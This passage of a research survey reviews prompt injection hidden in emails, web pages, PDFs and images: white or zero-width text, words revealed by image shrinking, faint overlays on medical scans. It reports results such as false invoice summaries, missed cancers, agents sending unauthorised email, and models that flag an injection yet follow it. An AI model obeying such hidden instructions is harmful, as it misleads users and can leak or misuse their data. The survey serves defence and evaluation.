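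The hints were in the operator's instructions, which the sender of an email does not control, so the low figures are the better guide to an ordinary attack on these models. Those figures do not show that the models could not read the letters, because a model might read an instruction and ignore it. Goodside's example also shows that ChatGPT could once read and follow such text without help.

### Legitimate uses

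Many legitimate emails contain hidden text. Most mail programs show a short preview beside each subject line in the inbox. Mapp's *Customize the Email Preview Text in an HTML Email (Preheader)*, a guide for users of a marketing program, explains that the preview normally comes from the email's first visible text. That text may be a menu or a legal notice, so the guide tells senders to put a better sentence at the top and hide it. The recipient can read this sentence in the inbox but not in the opened email.

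Hidden text of this kind could once send an email to the spam folder, but it is now common and does not affect delivery, according to Litmus' *The Ultimate Guide to Email Preview Text*. If the chosen sentence is short, the mail program fills the rest of the preview with whatever text comes next. Litmus' *The Preview Text Hack You May Want to Use in Every Email* recommends preventing this with a chain of zero-width characters. An ordinary newsletter may therefore contain both a sentence hidden by styling and a long run of invisible characters.

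Some emails also contain separate layouts for phones and large screens, and the mail program hides the one that doesn't suit the screen. Office files can also contain text that is not displayed. In 2,229 real files, Li found hidden text in 7% of the Word documents and speaker notes in 71% of the presentations. A filter that flagged all undisplayed text would therefore flag most presentations.

Deleting all undisplayed text from an email would remove preview lines, break layouts and take picture descriptions away from blind readers. An assistant can avoid much of this damage by deleting the text only from the model's copy. That copy would still lose the picture descriptions, which may be most of the content in a newsletter made up largely of pictures.

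The damage done by deleting characters also depends on their type. Graves points out that deleting every zero-width character can damage text in Indian scripts and break up emoji made of several joined characters. Deleting tag characters breaks little more than a few regional flag emoji.

### Earlier uses against search engines and spam filters

Long before language models, people hid text from readers but left it readable by software. According to *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026), people used white text on a white background 25 years ago to improve a page's search ranking. The search engine indexed words that visitors could not see. Google's spam policies for web search now cover hidden text and links.

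Spammers use hidden text to get past filters. Cisco Talos' *Seasoning email threats with hidden text salting* (2025) describes senders who add irrelevant characters or words, known as salt, to confuse software that looks for brand names and suspicious phrases. In one phishing email, the visible text was in English, but hidden French words misled Microsoft's language detection. In another, zero-width characters separated the letters of the brand name Norton LifeLock. Cisco Talos found hidden content far more often in spam than in legitimate email.

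Salt usually contains no instructions, but it can still mislead a language model. Cisco Talos gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the source of a phishing email that urged the reader to keep their password. The model classified the email as a request for action. After the researchers added hidden text, the model classified it as an attempt to schedule a meeting.

Hidden text aimed at chatbots appeared soon after chatbots began to read web pages. Murray traces the idea to March 2023, when Mark Riedl put false information in white text on a personal web page and Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeated it.

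### Why the remedies differ from those for images

Hidden words in an email are in the message's source from the moment the sender writes them, so anyone who opens the source can find them, and software can search for them. By contrast, a picture hidden in a larger image appears only after software shrinks that image, and a different size or resampling method may never produce it.

A developer can protect images by choosing a safer resampling method or by not shrinking them. For email, the developer has to determine which text the user can see. Gibney recommends passing only that text to the model.

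A check for invisible text has to run before the text is extracted. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out in *CrackedPDFs* that extracting text from PDF files discards positions, fonts and other evidence that a passage was invisible. A filter that receives only the extracted words can check their content but not whether they were visible.

Khodayari and colleagues measured how much losing this evidence affects the models. They took 100 of the instructions they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats.

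| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the drawn page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response from the web server | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The models followed hidden instructions most often in plain text, where nothing marked them as hidden. This is partly because some models failed on HTML and raw responses, which were too long for them. But the models rarely failed on snapshots, and they resisted the instructions as well there as in HTML. Keeping the page's structure therefore seems to help, although the models rarely followed the instructions in any format and the test covered only summaries of web pages.

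Software can also draw the document and compare the visible words with the stored ones, as Murray's PhantomLint does. But an email can look different on a phone and a laptop, so the comparison may depend on the device. Giving the model a picture of the email instead of its text would keep out words that the mail program never draws, but it costs more, and the picture may have to be shrunk.

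## Controlled experiments with images

In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the pictures, the request and the model, then measure the attack success rate, which is the share of trials that meet their definition of success. Success may mean that the model reads the hidden words, follows them, or only gives an answer it should not have given, so rates from different studies aren't directly comparable.

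### From altered pixels to written words

*Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments on two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. Writing an instruction on a picture in plain letters had no effect on either model. The researchers then used their full access to the models to compute pixel changes that made a model produce a chosen answer. In one example, LLaVA began to talk like a pirate but could still discuss the picture. The changes contained no legible words, although the model's first answer repeated the instruction, so the user could see it. The paper gives examples instead of success rates, and the researchers did not try to make the changes hard to see.

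They also pointed out that a chatbot without access to email can still receive a picture from an email if the user pastes it into the chat.

Later models read text in pictures well, so an attacker can write the instruction on the picture without needing access to the model.

### Cancer images and surgical videos

Doctors may start using vision-language models to describe scans, and several people often handle a scan before it reaches a hospital. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an added instruction could make these models miss a cancer. The researchers used images of 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including scans, skin photographs and tissue slides. They asked four models to describe each image, with and without an instruction to call the organ healthy, and made 594 attacks in total. A physician judged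 whether each answer missed the cancer.

| Model | Missed the cancer without the instruction | Missed it with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The models missed many cancers even without an attack, so Clusmann and colleagues defined the attack success rate as the miss rate with an attack minus the miss rate without one. For GPT-4o, the difference is 67 percentage points. The table combines results for instructions placed in the typed request, in the medical image itself, and in another image sent just before it. Instructions in the preceding image did the least harm.

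In some trials, the researchers made the letters tiny or gave them almost the same colour as the background. This hardly changed the miss rates of GPT-4o and Reka Core. But low contrast reduced the miss rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 58% to 33%, and that of Claude 3 Opus from 69% to 14%. Since Claude 3 Opus missed 35% of the cancers with no instruction, the faint text probably had no effect on it. The miss rate doesn't show whether the model couldn't read the text or read it and ignored it.

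Clusmann and colleagues describe the tiny and faint text as not obvious to human observers, but they don't report testing this with viewers. They sent images 4,457 pixels wide, which OpenAI's published resizing rule would shrink to about 1,200 pixels before GPT-4o received them. Because they didn't vary the size, their results don't show whether shrinking helped or hindered the attack.

Two of the same researchers later worked on a similar study of surgical videos, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026). The team gave four models 100 short clips and asked questions such as whether a polyp or a surgical needle was visible. When misleading text stayed on screen for the whole clip, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most robust model, and from 70% to 16% for Qwen 2.5-VL.

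They also tried less conspicuous text on ten clips that showed bleeding. The table gives the share of answers that correctly reported it.

| Model | No added text | Plain overlay | Text styled as device information | Small red text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 57% | 90% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 77% | 93% | 87% |
| o4-mini-high | 80% | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 100% | 42% | 58% | 88% |

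The less conspicuous text usually misled the models less than the plain overlay did, though with only ten clips the smaller differences may be due to chance. The overlay falsely stated that no bleeding had been detected. A model that repeats this statement is relying on the text over the picture, not obeying a command, so a defence that checks only for commands would miss the overlay.

### Less visible text works less often

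Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, measured this trade-off on everyday photographs. The photographs carried written instructions telling GPT-4 Turbo to output a fixed word instead of a description. When the text was large and brightly coloured, the 12 instructions worked 73% to 100% of the time. The researchers then tested eight of the best instructions at five much smaller sizes. The smallest size never worked in 800 attempts, and the largest worked 303 times.

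Blending the letters into the background also lowered the success rate. The best blending method reached 64%, while another never exceeded 25%. The attack might succeed less than 64% of the time in ordinary use, because the researchers sent each photograph without a typed request. GPT-4 Turbo therefore had only the attacker's instruction to follow, whereas it would normally have to choose between that instruction and the user's request.

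In *Visual Bias Injection Attacks on Image Editing Pipelines via Hidden Cue Amplification* (2026), volunteers looked at pictures containing faint cues that an image-editing model might bring out when it redrew the picture. Depending on their pattern, 70% to 88% of the cues went unnoticed. When the researchers doubled the strength of the cues, 30% to 67% went unnoticed. Among the unnoticed cues, stronger ones generally affected the edited picture more often. An attacker who strengthens a cue to make it work therefore also makes it easier to notice.

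### Text that models read only after shrinking

Shrinking the image could in principle avoid this trade-off, because the words need to be legible only in the smaller version. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this works.

The researchers combined 30 short instructions with 10 kinds of detailed scene, such as a snowy pine forest or a coral reef, to make 300 pictures of 512 by 512 pixels. They used Qwen2.5-VL, which was not one of the four commercial models in the test, to select training examples for their picture generator, and they finalized the 300 pictures before showing them to those four models. The results therefore show that the effect carries over to models that the pictures were not tuned for.

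The researchers showed each model every picture twice, at full size and at 64 by 64 pixels, and each time asked it to describe the picture and report any text it could see. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, did not see the pictures but compared each description with the hidden instruction to judge whether the description contained it.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the instruction at 64 pixels but not at 512. The attack succeeded in 62.67% of trials for Qwen3.5-Plus, 60.33% for GPT-4o, 57.67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 54.33% for Gemini 3 Flash. The average was 58.75%, compared with 41.08% for images from an existing generator without the researchers' extra training.

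The researchers then shrank the same 300 pictures less severely.

| Size after shrinking | Reduction in each direction | Average success | Individual models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8 times | 58.75% | 54.33% to 62.67% |
| 128 × 128 | 4 times | 17.68% | 7.0% to 30.7% |
| 224 × 224 | 2.3 times | 6.85% | at most 10.7% |
| 336 × 336 | 1.5 times | 5.60% | at most 10.7% |

The success rate falls steeply as the picture gets larger. Some of the remaining 5.60% may be unrelated to size, since a model can describe the same picture differently when asked again. Asking about the full-size pictures twice would have shown how often that happens, but Zhao and colleagues do not report doing this.

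#### Why the text may still be visible to people

The definition uses the model's answer at 512 pixels as a stand-in for what the user sees, but a person might notice words that a model leaves out of its description. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that meeting their criterion does not mean people cannot see the text.

There is also a specific reason to expect that people sometimes would. The letters in these pictures consist of broad light and dark areas within a busy texture, and shrinking removes the fine detail that distracts from them. Unlike the wolf hidden in a picture of a sheep, the letters do not depend on software skipping pixels. When the researchers used area averaging, which skips no pixels, in a separate test of 100 pictures, the success rate fell only from 68% to 67%.

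Squinting at a picture or stepping back from it also hides the fine detail and leaves the broad areas visible. Someone scrolling past a small preview may therefore read words that someone examining the full-size picture misses.

The definition can also undercount. If a model reads the instruction at both sizes, the trial counts as a failure, even though this result would still suit an attacker as long as the user noticed nothing. The rates in the table therefore measure how often shrinking the image changed what the model reported, not how often the model could read the text. Only a test with human viewers could show how often users were unable to read it.

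### Reading an instruction and acting on it

The 58.75% also does not measure whether the models would obey the text, because they only had to report it. Zhao and colleagues tested actions separately with web agents, models that operate a web browser. Each agent opened a page with one of the 300 pictures, some ordinary form controls and ten elements that stood for things an attacker might want the agent to click.

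| What the agent did | Gemini 3 Flash, baseline | Gemini 3 Flash, hidden text | GPT-4o, baseline | GPT-4o, hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated the hidden instruction | 37.33% | 67.67% | 12.67% | 30.33% |
| Took an action the attacker wanted | 2.33% | 4.00% | 1.67% | 3.67% |
| Did both | 2.33% | 4.00% | 1.00% | 3.67% |

With the researchers' pictures, Gemini 3 Flash stated the instruction in 203 of 300 cases and acted on it in 12. With the baseline pictures, it stated the instruction in 112 cases and acted on it in 7. The researchers' pictures made the model much more likely to read the instruction, but once it had read it, it acted on it about 6% of the time with either set.

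For GPT-4o, the share rose from 3 of 38 cases to 11 of 91, but there are too few cases to show a real change. Even the overall increases in harmful actions, from 7 to 12 and from 5 to 11, could easily be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that hidden text can influence an agent but does not reliably control it.

Two of the test's instructions make even these figures hard to apply to real browsing. The researchers told the agents to look for hidden text, which users rarely ask them to do, so the rates at which the agents noticed it are probably too high. The researchers also told the agents to use the controls on the page, so an agent may click one of the attacker's elements because of that request rather than because of the picture.

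The paper also does not define its baseline, but the agents stated the hidden instruction in more than a third of Gemini's baseline cases. Either the baseline pictures also contained the text, or something else on the page revealed it.

The web page also displayed the picture at its full 512 pixels, so this did not test shrinking it to 64 pixels. Gemini 3 Flash still stated the instruction in two thirds of cases. This suggests that a model is more likely to notice the text in the full-size pictures when it is looking for it than when it is only describing what it sees. The same may be true of people.

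### What *Chameleon* measured

*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, December 2025), a smaller study, reports much higher success. It used 20 large images and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program altered an image, had it shrunk, showed the small version to the model, and used the model's answer to choose the next alteration. It stopped when it succeeded or after 50 rounds. It succeeded in 87 of 100 trials with one search method and in 91 with another.

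The abstract reports a different success rate, 84.5%, against 32.1% for "static" attacks that do not adapt to the model's answers. It also states that the attack reduced the accuracy of decisions in multi-step tasks by more than 45%. None of these three numbers appears in the results. The results compare the two search methods only with each other, so they do not support the claim that adaptive attacks beat static ones, and they do not include a multi-step task.

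#### No test of shrinking itself

Zeeshan and Satti attribute their success to shrinking, but the program changed pixels throughout the image, and such changes can confuse a model at any size. Showing the model the same altered images without shrinking them would have separated the two effects, but they report no such control.

One of Zeeshan and Satti's results is evidence against shrinking as the cause. The attack's success rate was between 86% and 92% whether they used nearest neighbour, bilinear or bicubic resampling. If the attack depended on skipped pixels, the rate should vary more than this, because the three methods use different pixels. They take the similar rates as a sign that the attack works on many systems, but the rates would also be similar if the alterations confused the model regardless of how the image was shrunk.

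#### A broad definition of success

The paper describes success as carrying out the injected instruction or achieving the attacker's goal. But its success rates, 87% and 91%, are identical to the rates it reports for "unintended classifications or responses". A model that mistakes a damaged picture of a cat for a dog gives an unintended response without having read or obeyed an instruction.

Other details fit this explanation. The attack failed mostly on complex images whose distinguishing features were still recognisable after shrinking. The model's stated confidence also fell by about 0.2 on average, as one would expect if the picture had become harder to recognise. The paper does not report how often the model read a particular hidden sentence.

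Repeated attempts can also inflate the count of successes. If a model gives an unintended answer by chance 5% of the time, the probability of getting at least one in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Querying the model just as often with unaltered images would have shown how much of the success was due to chance.

The number of queries is uncertain. The program needs an answer from the model in every round, but the paper reports an average of 23.4 rounds and only 12.47 queries for the first search method.

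Zeeshan and Satti call the changes imperceptible based on a formula for the average difference between pixels. For the first search method, the average difference is equivalent to about 22 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, which could easily be visible as grain in a clear sky. As with the medical images, they report no test of whether viewers notice the changes.

### Why the two sets of figures differ

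*Chameleon*'s 87% and 91% do not necessarily contradict the 58.75% that Zhao and colleagues found, or the 4% or less of cases in which their agents acted, because these figures measure different things.

| Figure | What counts as success | When the pictures were final |
|---|---|---|
| 87% and 91%, Zeeshan and Satti | an unintended answer | after repeated queries to the model under test |
| 58.75%, Zhao and colleagues | the model reports the hidden text at 64 pixels but not at 512 | before any query to the models under test |
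| 4.00% and 3.67%, Zhao and colleagues | an agent takes an action the attacker wanted | before any query to the models under test |

A model can give an unintended answer for many reasons, but it is much less likely to read a specific hidden phrase by accident. In the web test, most attempts failed at the next step, which was acting on the phrase. Someone who can query a model dozens of times while preparing each picture also has a large advantage over someone who has to send a finished picture without testing it.

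Zhao and colleagues give the better evidence on shrinking because they compared the same picture at two sizes and checked for specific words. Zeeshan and Satti show that an automated search can make Gemini 2.5 Flash answer wrongly, but not that the model followed hidden instructions. Neither study measures how often text hidden in skipped pixels works, which is the method closest to the sheep and the wolf.

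### Tested sizes and sizes in use

Zhao and colleagues call the 64-pixel setting a stress test, and products rarely shrink a picture that far. Claude and GPT-6 Astra both receive a 512-pixel picture unchanged, even at GPT-6 Astra's "low" setting. Google lists a 256-pixel setting for its open model Gemma 3n, which would halve the picture. The closest size in the experiment was 224 pixels, where the attack worked in 6.85% of cases. An app could still send the model a tiny preview, but it would get worse answers to ordinary questions. Anthropic warns that Claude may make mistakes on images under 200 pixels.

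An attacker could also start with a larger picture. All the originals in the experiment were 512 pixels wide, so the results can't show whether the effect depends on the picture's final size or on the factor by which it shrinks. If it depends on the factor, a picture of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels would be enough for GPT-6 Astra's "low" setting, which shrinks it eightfold to 512 pixels. The smaller version would also have room for a longer instruction than the few words that fit into 64 pixels.

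Some services limit this. Anthropic rejects images more than 8,000 pixels wide or high, so its own resizing shrinks a square picture by at most about 4.1 times in each direction for Claude 4.7 and later models, or 7.3 times for earlier ones. GPT-6 Astra's default setting doesn't shrink such pictures.

Text in a larger picture is also harder to hide from the user. To fit a 4,096-pixel square on a screen 1,080 pixels high, the viewing program has to shrink it almost fourfold. In the experiment, a fourfold reduction led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to report, in 30.7% of cases, text it had missed at full size. A person looking at the reduced picture might see the words too.

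## Controlled experiments with emails and web pages

A model normally receives hidden email text as ordinary characters, so it can read the text easily. Experiments with emails and web pages therefore mostly measure what a model does after it reads the instruction. Their success rates range from under 1% to 100%, largely because the researchers built different systems and defined success differently.

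### Ten false summaries of one email

Gibney, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, built the Outlook summariser used in the test described earlier. It runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The summariser's software joined the email's headers and body into a single text. The operator only instructed the model to summarise emails.

Gibney tested the model on two emails that looked the same in Outlook, except that one had extra white space before the sign-off. Nearly half of that email's text was hidden. The hidden text gave a different invoice amount and date, and included an instruction not to mention the hidden passage. Gibney chose four checks in advance, then had the model summarise each email ten times.

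| What the summary contained | Clean email | Altered email |
|---|---|---|
| The false amount, €46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The false date, 3 September | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The real deadline, 21 August | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| A name from the real email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The false amount was more than five times the real one. None of the summaries mentioned the hidden passage or mixed the two sets of facts, so someone who read only the summary had no reason to be suspicious.

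The test checked whether the instructions were hidden from the user, reached the model and were followed, but it used only one message and one model. The summariser had no safeguards, and Gibney calls this the most vulnerable way to build one. Gibney expects other models to give similar results in an equally unprotected system, but did not test any.

Gibney also set the model's randomness to zero, so the ten runs were close to repeats of a single trial. They show that the result is stable, but not that all such emails would work. Even ten successes with ten different emails would be weak evidence for a 100% success rate, because an attack that works 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

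### Separating the hiding from the instruction

The altered email combined invisible text, false facts and a command. Gibney notes that the test does not show whether the hiding or the instruction would work on its own. A better design would compare four versions of the email.

| | False facts only | False facts and a command |
|---|---|---|
| Visible to the user | Does the model report the contradiction? | Does the model obey a command that anyone can see? |
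| Hidden from the user | Do hidden facts get into the summary without a command? | Gibney's test |

Comparing visible and hidden text matters most when the model receives some sign of which text is hidden. In Gibney's test, it probably received none. The 537 displayed and 472 hidden characters add up to exactly the 1,009 sent to the model, which suggests that the model received the text without its styling. If so, the same words in visible type would have given the model the same input, and hiding them affected only what the user saw.

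A better design would also test many messages on several models, run with their ordinary randomness, and include systems with and without safeguards. It should include emails with harmless hidden text, such as the preview lines in newsletters, to check whether hidden text disturbs the summary even when it is harmless.

In the test of invisible characters described earlier, Graves included questions with nothing hidden in them, repeated each condition at least three times at an ordinary randomness setting, and compared two wordings of the hidden instruction. The first only asked for a particular answer, and the second also told the model to disregard its earlier instructions. The second wording lowered compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% for Claude Opus 4 and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, but raised it from 43.7% to 59.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.

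Sonnet's compliance may have risen because of extra help with decoding rather than the aggressive wording. Graves always paired the aggressive wording with a full explanation of how to decode the hidden text, while the figures for the plain wording seem to include runs with less help or none. This makes the falls for the other two models more convincing, because their compliance dropped despite the extra help.

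### Summaries of altered web pages

In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) tested Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Google's Gemma 9B IT on 282 web pages, half of them clean and half with a hidden instruction. They hid each instruction in one of eight places, chosen at random, such as an HTML comment, transparent text or an image's description. They gave the models both the HTML and the visible text of each page and asked for a one-paragraph summary.

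The researchers read each summary to judge whether the hidden instruction had influenced it. They also compared the summaries of each page's clean and altered versions, scoring their similarity in wording (ROUGE-L) and in meaning (SBERT similarity).

| | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 9B IT |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries influenced by the instruction | 41 of 140 (29.29%) | 22 of 140 (15.71%) |
| Average similarity in wording | 0.301 | 0.327 |
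| Average similarity in meaning | 0.698 | 0.695 |

The paper's numbers are inconsistent. It also gives the rates as 29.08% and 15.60%, which are the same counts divided by 141, and in one place it gives the number of pages as 28.

ROUGE-L depends on the longest series of words that occurs in both summaries in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has *L* words and the summaries have *m* and *n* words, the score is 2*L*/(*m* + *n*). Two 100-word summaries that score 0.30 therefore share 30 words in the same order. SBERT similarity compares numerical representations of the two texts, so it can be high even when the wording differs.

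Neither score is good evidence of an attack, because a model can word its summary differently each time. Verma and Yadav do not report how similar two summaries of the same clean page would be. The instructions influenced Llama almost twice as often as Gemma, yet the two models' summaries have nearly the same average similarity in meaning. The scores therefore seem to reflect mostly ordinary variation.

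The manual judgements are more useful, but they count any visible influence. In the paper's main example, a hidden instruction made the model write like a pirate, but it still summarised the page correctly. A user would notice the pirate style immediately, whereas Gibney's false invoice looked normal. In its summary of the clean version, the model described the text as nonsensical business jargon, so the page appears to have contained filler. Results might differ on pages with real content.

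Four of the eight hiding places produced all the successes, and three of those four (page metadata, comments and transparent text) produced all but two. A result for one hiding place may therefore not apply to another, even with the same model.

### Instructions copied from real websites

In the experiments above, the researchers wrote the instructions themselves. The summarising test by Khodayari and colleagues, described earlier, used instructions from real websites, and models rarely followed them. Small models followed them most often, at 8.0% on plain text, while the averages for medium, large and closed-source models were between 2.4% and 3.4%. The researchers checked all 5,200 answers by hand.

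Gibney's model had the same task but followed the hidden instructions every time. The difference probably arises because many of the instructions on real websites are crude. The people who write them often want to disrupt programs that copy web pages, so they ask for something unrelated, such as random numbers or a story. Gibney wrote the hidden text for a summariser and supplied facts that fit naturally into a summary. No one has compared the two kinds of instruction on the same system.

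Closed-source models pointed out the injected instruction in 25.1% of their answers, and small models in 4.8%. But in six cases a model warned about the instruction and followed it anyway.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, also found that models sometimes follow injected instructions that they can recognise as attacks. They compiled 38,675 pairs of web pages that are identical except for an injected instruction, which in most pairs came from a real website. They asked 15 models to carry out a task on the pages containing the instruction and, separately, to classify those pages as safe or not. In 74% of cases where a model followed an instruction, it had flagged the page as an attack in the separate test.

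Chen and colleagues also tried the original instructions on seven models in 1,024 tasks. The instructions succeeded in 0.49% to 4.00% of the tasks, depending on the model. After software revised them in response to each model's behaviour, they succeeded in more than half the tasks for six of the seven models. The original rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed. The tests do not cover hidden instructions, because every instruction had to appear in a screenshot of its page.

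### A contest to hijack an email assistant

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest with cash prizes to collect attacks on a simulated email assistant, described in *LLMail-Inject*. Participants wrote an email to the assistant's user, and won a level if the assistant responded by sending a particular message to a particular address without the user asking it to.

There were four scenarios:

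- The user asks for a summary of the two latest emails, one of which is the attacker's.
- The user asks for a summary of the ten latest emails, with the attacker's in the middle.
- The user asks about a project, and software picks the ten most relevant emails from the mailbox. The attacker's email has to be among them.
- The user asks about a budget. The attacker's email has to be among the ten most relevant, and the assistant has to send the attacker a profit forecast from another email.

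The organisers combined these scenarios with five defences and two models, Microsoft's Phi-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to make 40 levels. One defence, spotlighting, marks the text of the emails so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. Three others are meant to detect attacks: a Microsoft text classifier, a language model acting as a judge, and TaskTracker, which checks whether the model's internal state suggests that it has changed tasks after reading the emails. The fifth combines the other four.

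Over the contest's two phases, 839 people made 461,640 submissions. They knew which defence they faced and saw which stages each email had passed, but not the assistant's answer. The results below are from the first phase, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025.

| Stage | Submissions that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to the assistant | 371,000 | |
| Included in the model input | 362,000 | 98% |
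| Not detected as an attack | 180,000 | 50% |
| Assistant tried to send an email | 7,200 | 4% |
| Correct address | 6,100 | 85% |
| Correct content | 3,000 | 49% |

0.8% of submissions passed every stage. The detectors caught 21,400 emails that had made the assistant produce exactly the required message, about seven times as many as got through.

Emails that evaded detection were less effective at controlling the assistant, which tried to send an email in response to 4% of them, compared with 19% of the detected ones. Attackers therefore faced a trade-off similar to the one with text in images.

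#### Success per attempt and per team

The 0.8% understates what a persistent attacker could achieve, because participants could retry as often as they liked without penalty. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also calculated, for each level, the share of teams attempting it that eventually solved it. The table gives the results for the budget scenario with GPT-4o mini.

| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded |
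|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% |
| Language model as judge | 31.8% |
| All combined | 16.6% |

Across all scenarios, successful teams averaged 89 submissions before their first success against the text classifier and 506 against the judge. Someone attacking a real product might not get that many attempts and would rarely receive such detailed feedback.

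GPT-4o mini was hardest to attack in the scenario with only two emails. An assistant that reads ten emails may be at greater risk than one that reads only the latest few, although the position of the attacker's email also differed between the scenarios.

In the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. No submission then succeeded against GPT-4o mini with all the defences combined. The organisers had changed several things at once, so it is unclear which change helped most. Combining detectors can also increase false alarms. In a later check on 1,000 genuine business emails, a combination of detectors from the contest flagged 10% as attacks, although no single detector flagged more than 6%.

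#### Newer models and later contests

Abdelnabi and colleagues later tried the collected attacks on models that the contest had not used. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 22.8% against GPT-5. These figures are much higher than 0.8% partly because the researchers counted any unauthorised attempt to use the email tool and ran the models without the contest's detectors. They also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on the successful ones. Without revising any that failed, they found that 18% of the new attacks worked against GPT-5.4 mini and 2% against GPT-5.2.

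Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a later contest with 464 participants, about 272,000 attempts and 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker tries to make the assistant mark an important message as read and leave it out of the summary. An attack generally counted as a success only if it caused a harmful action and the assistant's final answer did not reveal it.

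The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use, partly because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for.

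Willison (2026) describes an informal contest in which about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts to extract secrets by email from an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, and none succeeded. The assistant had instructions never to reveal secrets or run commands because of an email. If every attempt was equally likely to work, this result makes a success rate above 0.05% unlikely. But attackers differ in skill, and Willison cautions that a more sophisticated one might still succeed.

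#### Obeying an instruction and hiding it

These contests tested whether models obey instructions in content they read, not whether people can see those instructions. In *LLMail-Inject*, the user was simulated and nobody checked how the emails looked on screen. Some successful attacks didn't need hiding because they read like ordinary requests from a colleague. Dziemian and colleagues required attackers to conceal the attack's effect on the assistant's answer, but a user who opened the original email might still have seen the instruction.

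### Hidden instructions in PDFs

Thienpreecha and Subramanian generated 29,322 PDF files for *CrackedPDFs* and hid instructions in 9,774 of them. They used software to confirm that each instruction was in the extracted text but not readable on the rendered page. This is evidence that instructions can also be hidden from users and delivered to models in PDFs, although no people looked at the pages.

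The study tested detectors, not whether a model would follow the instructions. PromptGuard, a text classifier from Meta, received only the extracted words and found 25% of the altered files in the test set. A detector that also used each PDF's structure found 971 of 973 and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files.

The detector performed worse on some hiding methods that it was not trained on. For one of them, it rated the altered file as more suspicious than its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. All the files were artificial, one-page documents, so the detector might perform differently on real ones.

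### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

| Study | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gibney | the summary gives the false amount and date | 10 of 10 runs |
| Verma and Yadav | the instruction visibly influences the summary | 29.29% and 15.71% of altered pages |
| Khodayari and colleagues | the model follows the instruction instead of summarising | 3.9% of runs on plain text |
| Chen and colleagues | the attacker's goal is met | 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, before revision |
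| Dziemian and colleagues | a harmful action that the answer generally must not reveal | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | the assistant sends the exact message and no detector objects | 0.8% of submissions in the first phase |

Model strength explains only part of the differences. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed Gibney's email every time, but attacks on it succeeded in only 1.3% of attempts in Dziemian and colleagues' contest and in 0.59% of tasks with the original instructions that Chen and colleagues collected. Gibney's figure comes from one carefully written message in an unprotected system, while the other two are averages over many attacks, including clumsy ones.

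A company that uses the same model in a product may remove hidden text before the model receives it, which would keep the hidden instructions in Gibney's email from reaching the model. The company may also mark the email as untrusted, run a detector, or check the summary against the visible message. Each of these defenses could lower the success rate, but a test without them cannot show by how much.

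A low attack success rate in an unprotected system does not guarantee safety. The instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected rarely worked, but they were not written for the systems tested. An attacker who can study a product and refine a message may do much better, even against safeguards. Researchers can only measure how well a particular product resists by testing that product, as they have done with Gemini and Copilot.

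## Demonstrations on products in use

Between June 2025 and March 2026, security researchers published at least five demonstrations in which a product already in use followed instructions from an image or an email.

| Published | Product | Where the instruction was | What the user had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | an email that looked like ordinary office mail | ask Copilot a question |
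| July 2025 | Gemini in Gmail | invisible text in an email | ask for a summary, then believe it |
| August 2025 | Gemini and other assistants | a picture with words that appeared only after shrinking | submit the picture |
| October 2025 | Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant | faint text in an image on a web page | take a screenshot and ask about it |
| March 2026 | Microsoft Copilot | text added to the end of an email | ask for a summary, then click a link |

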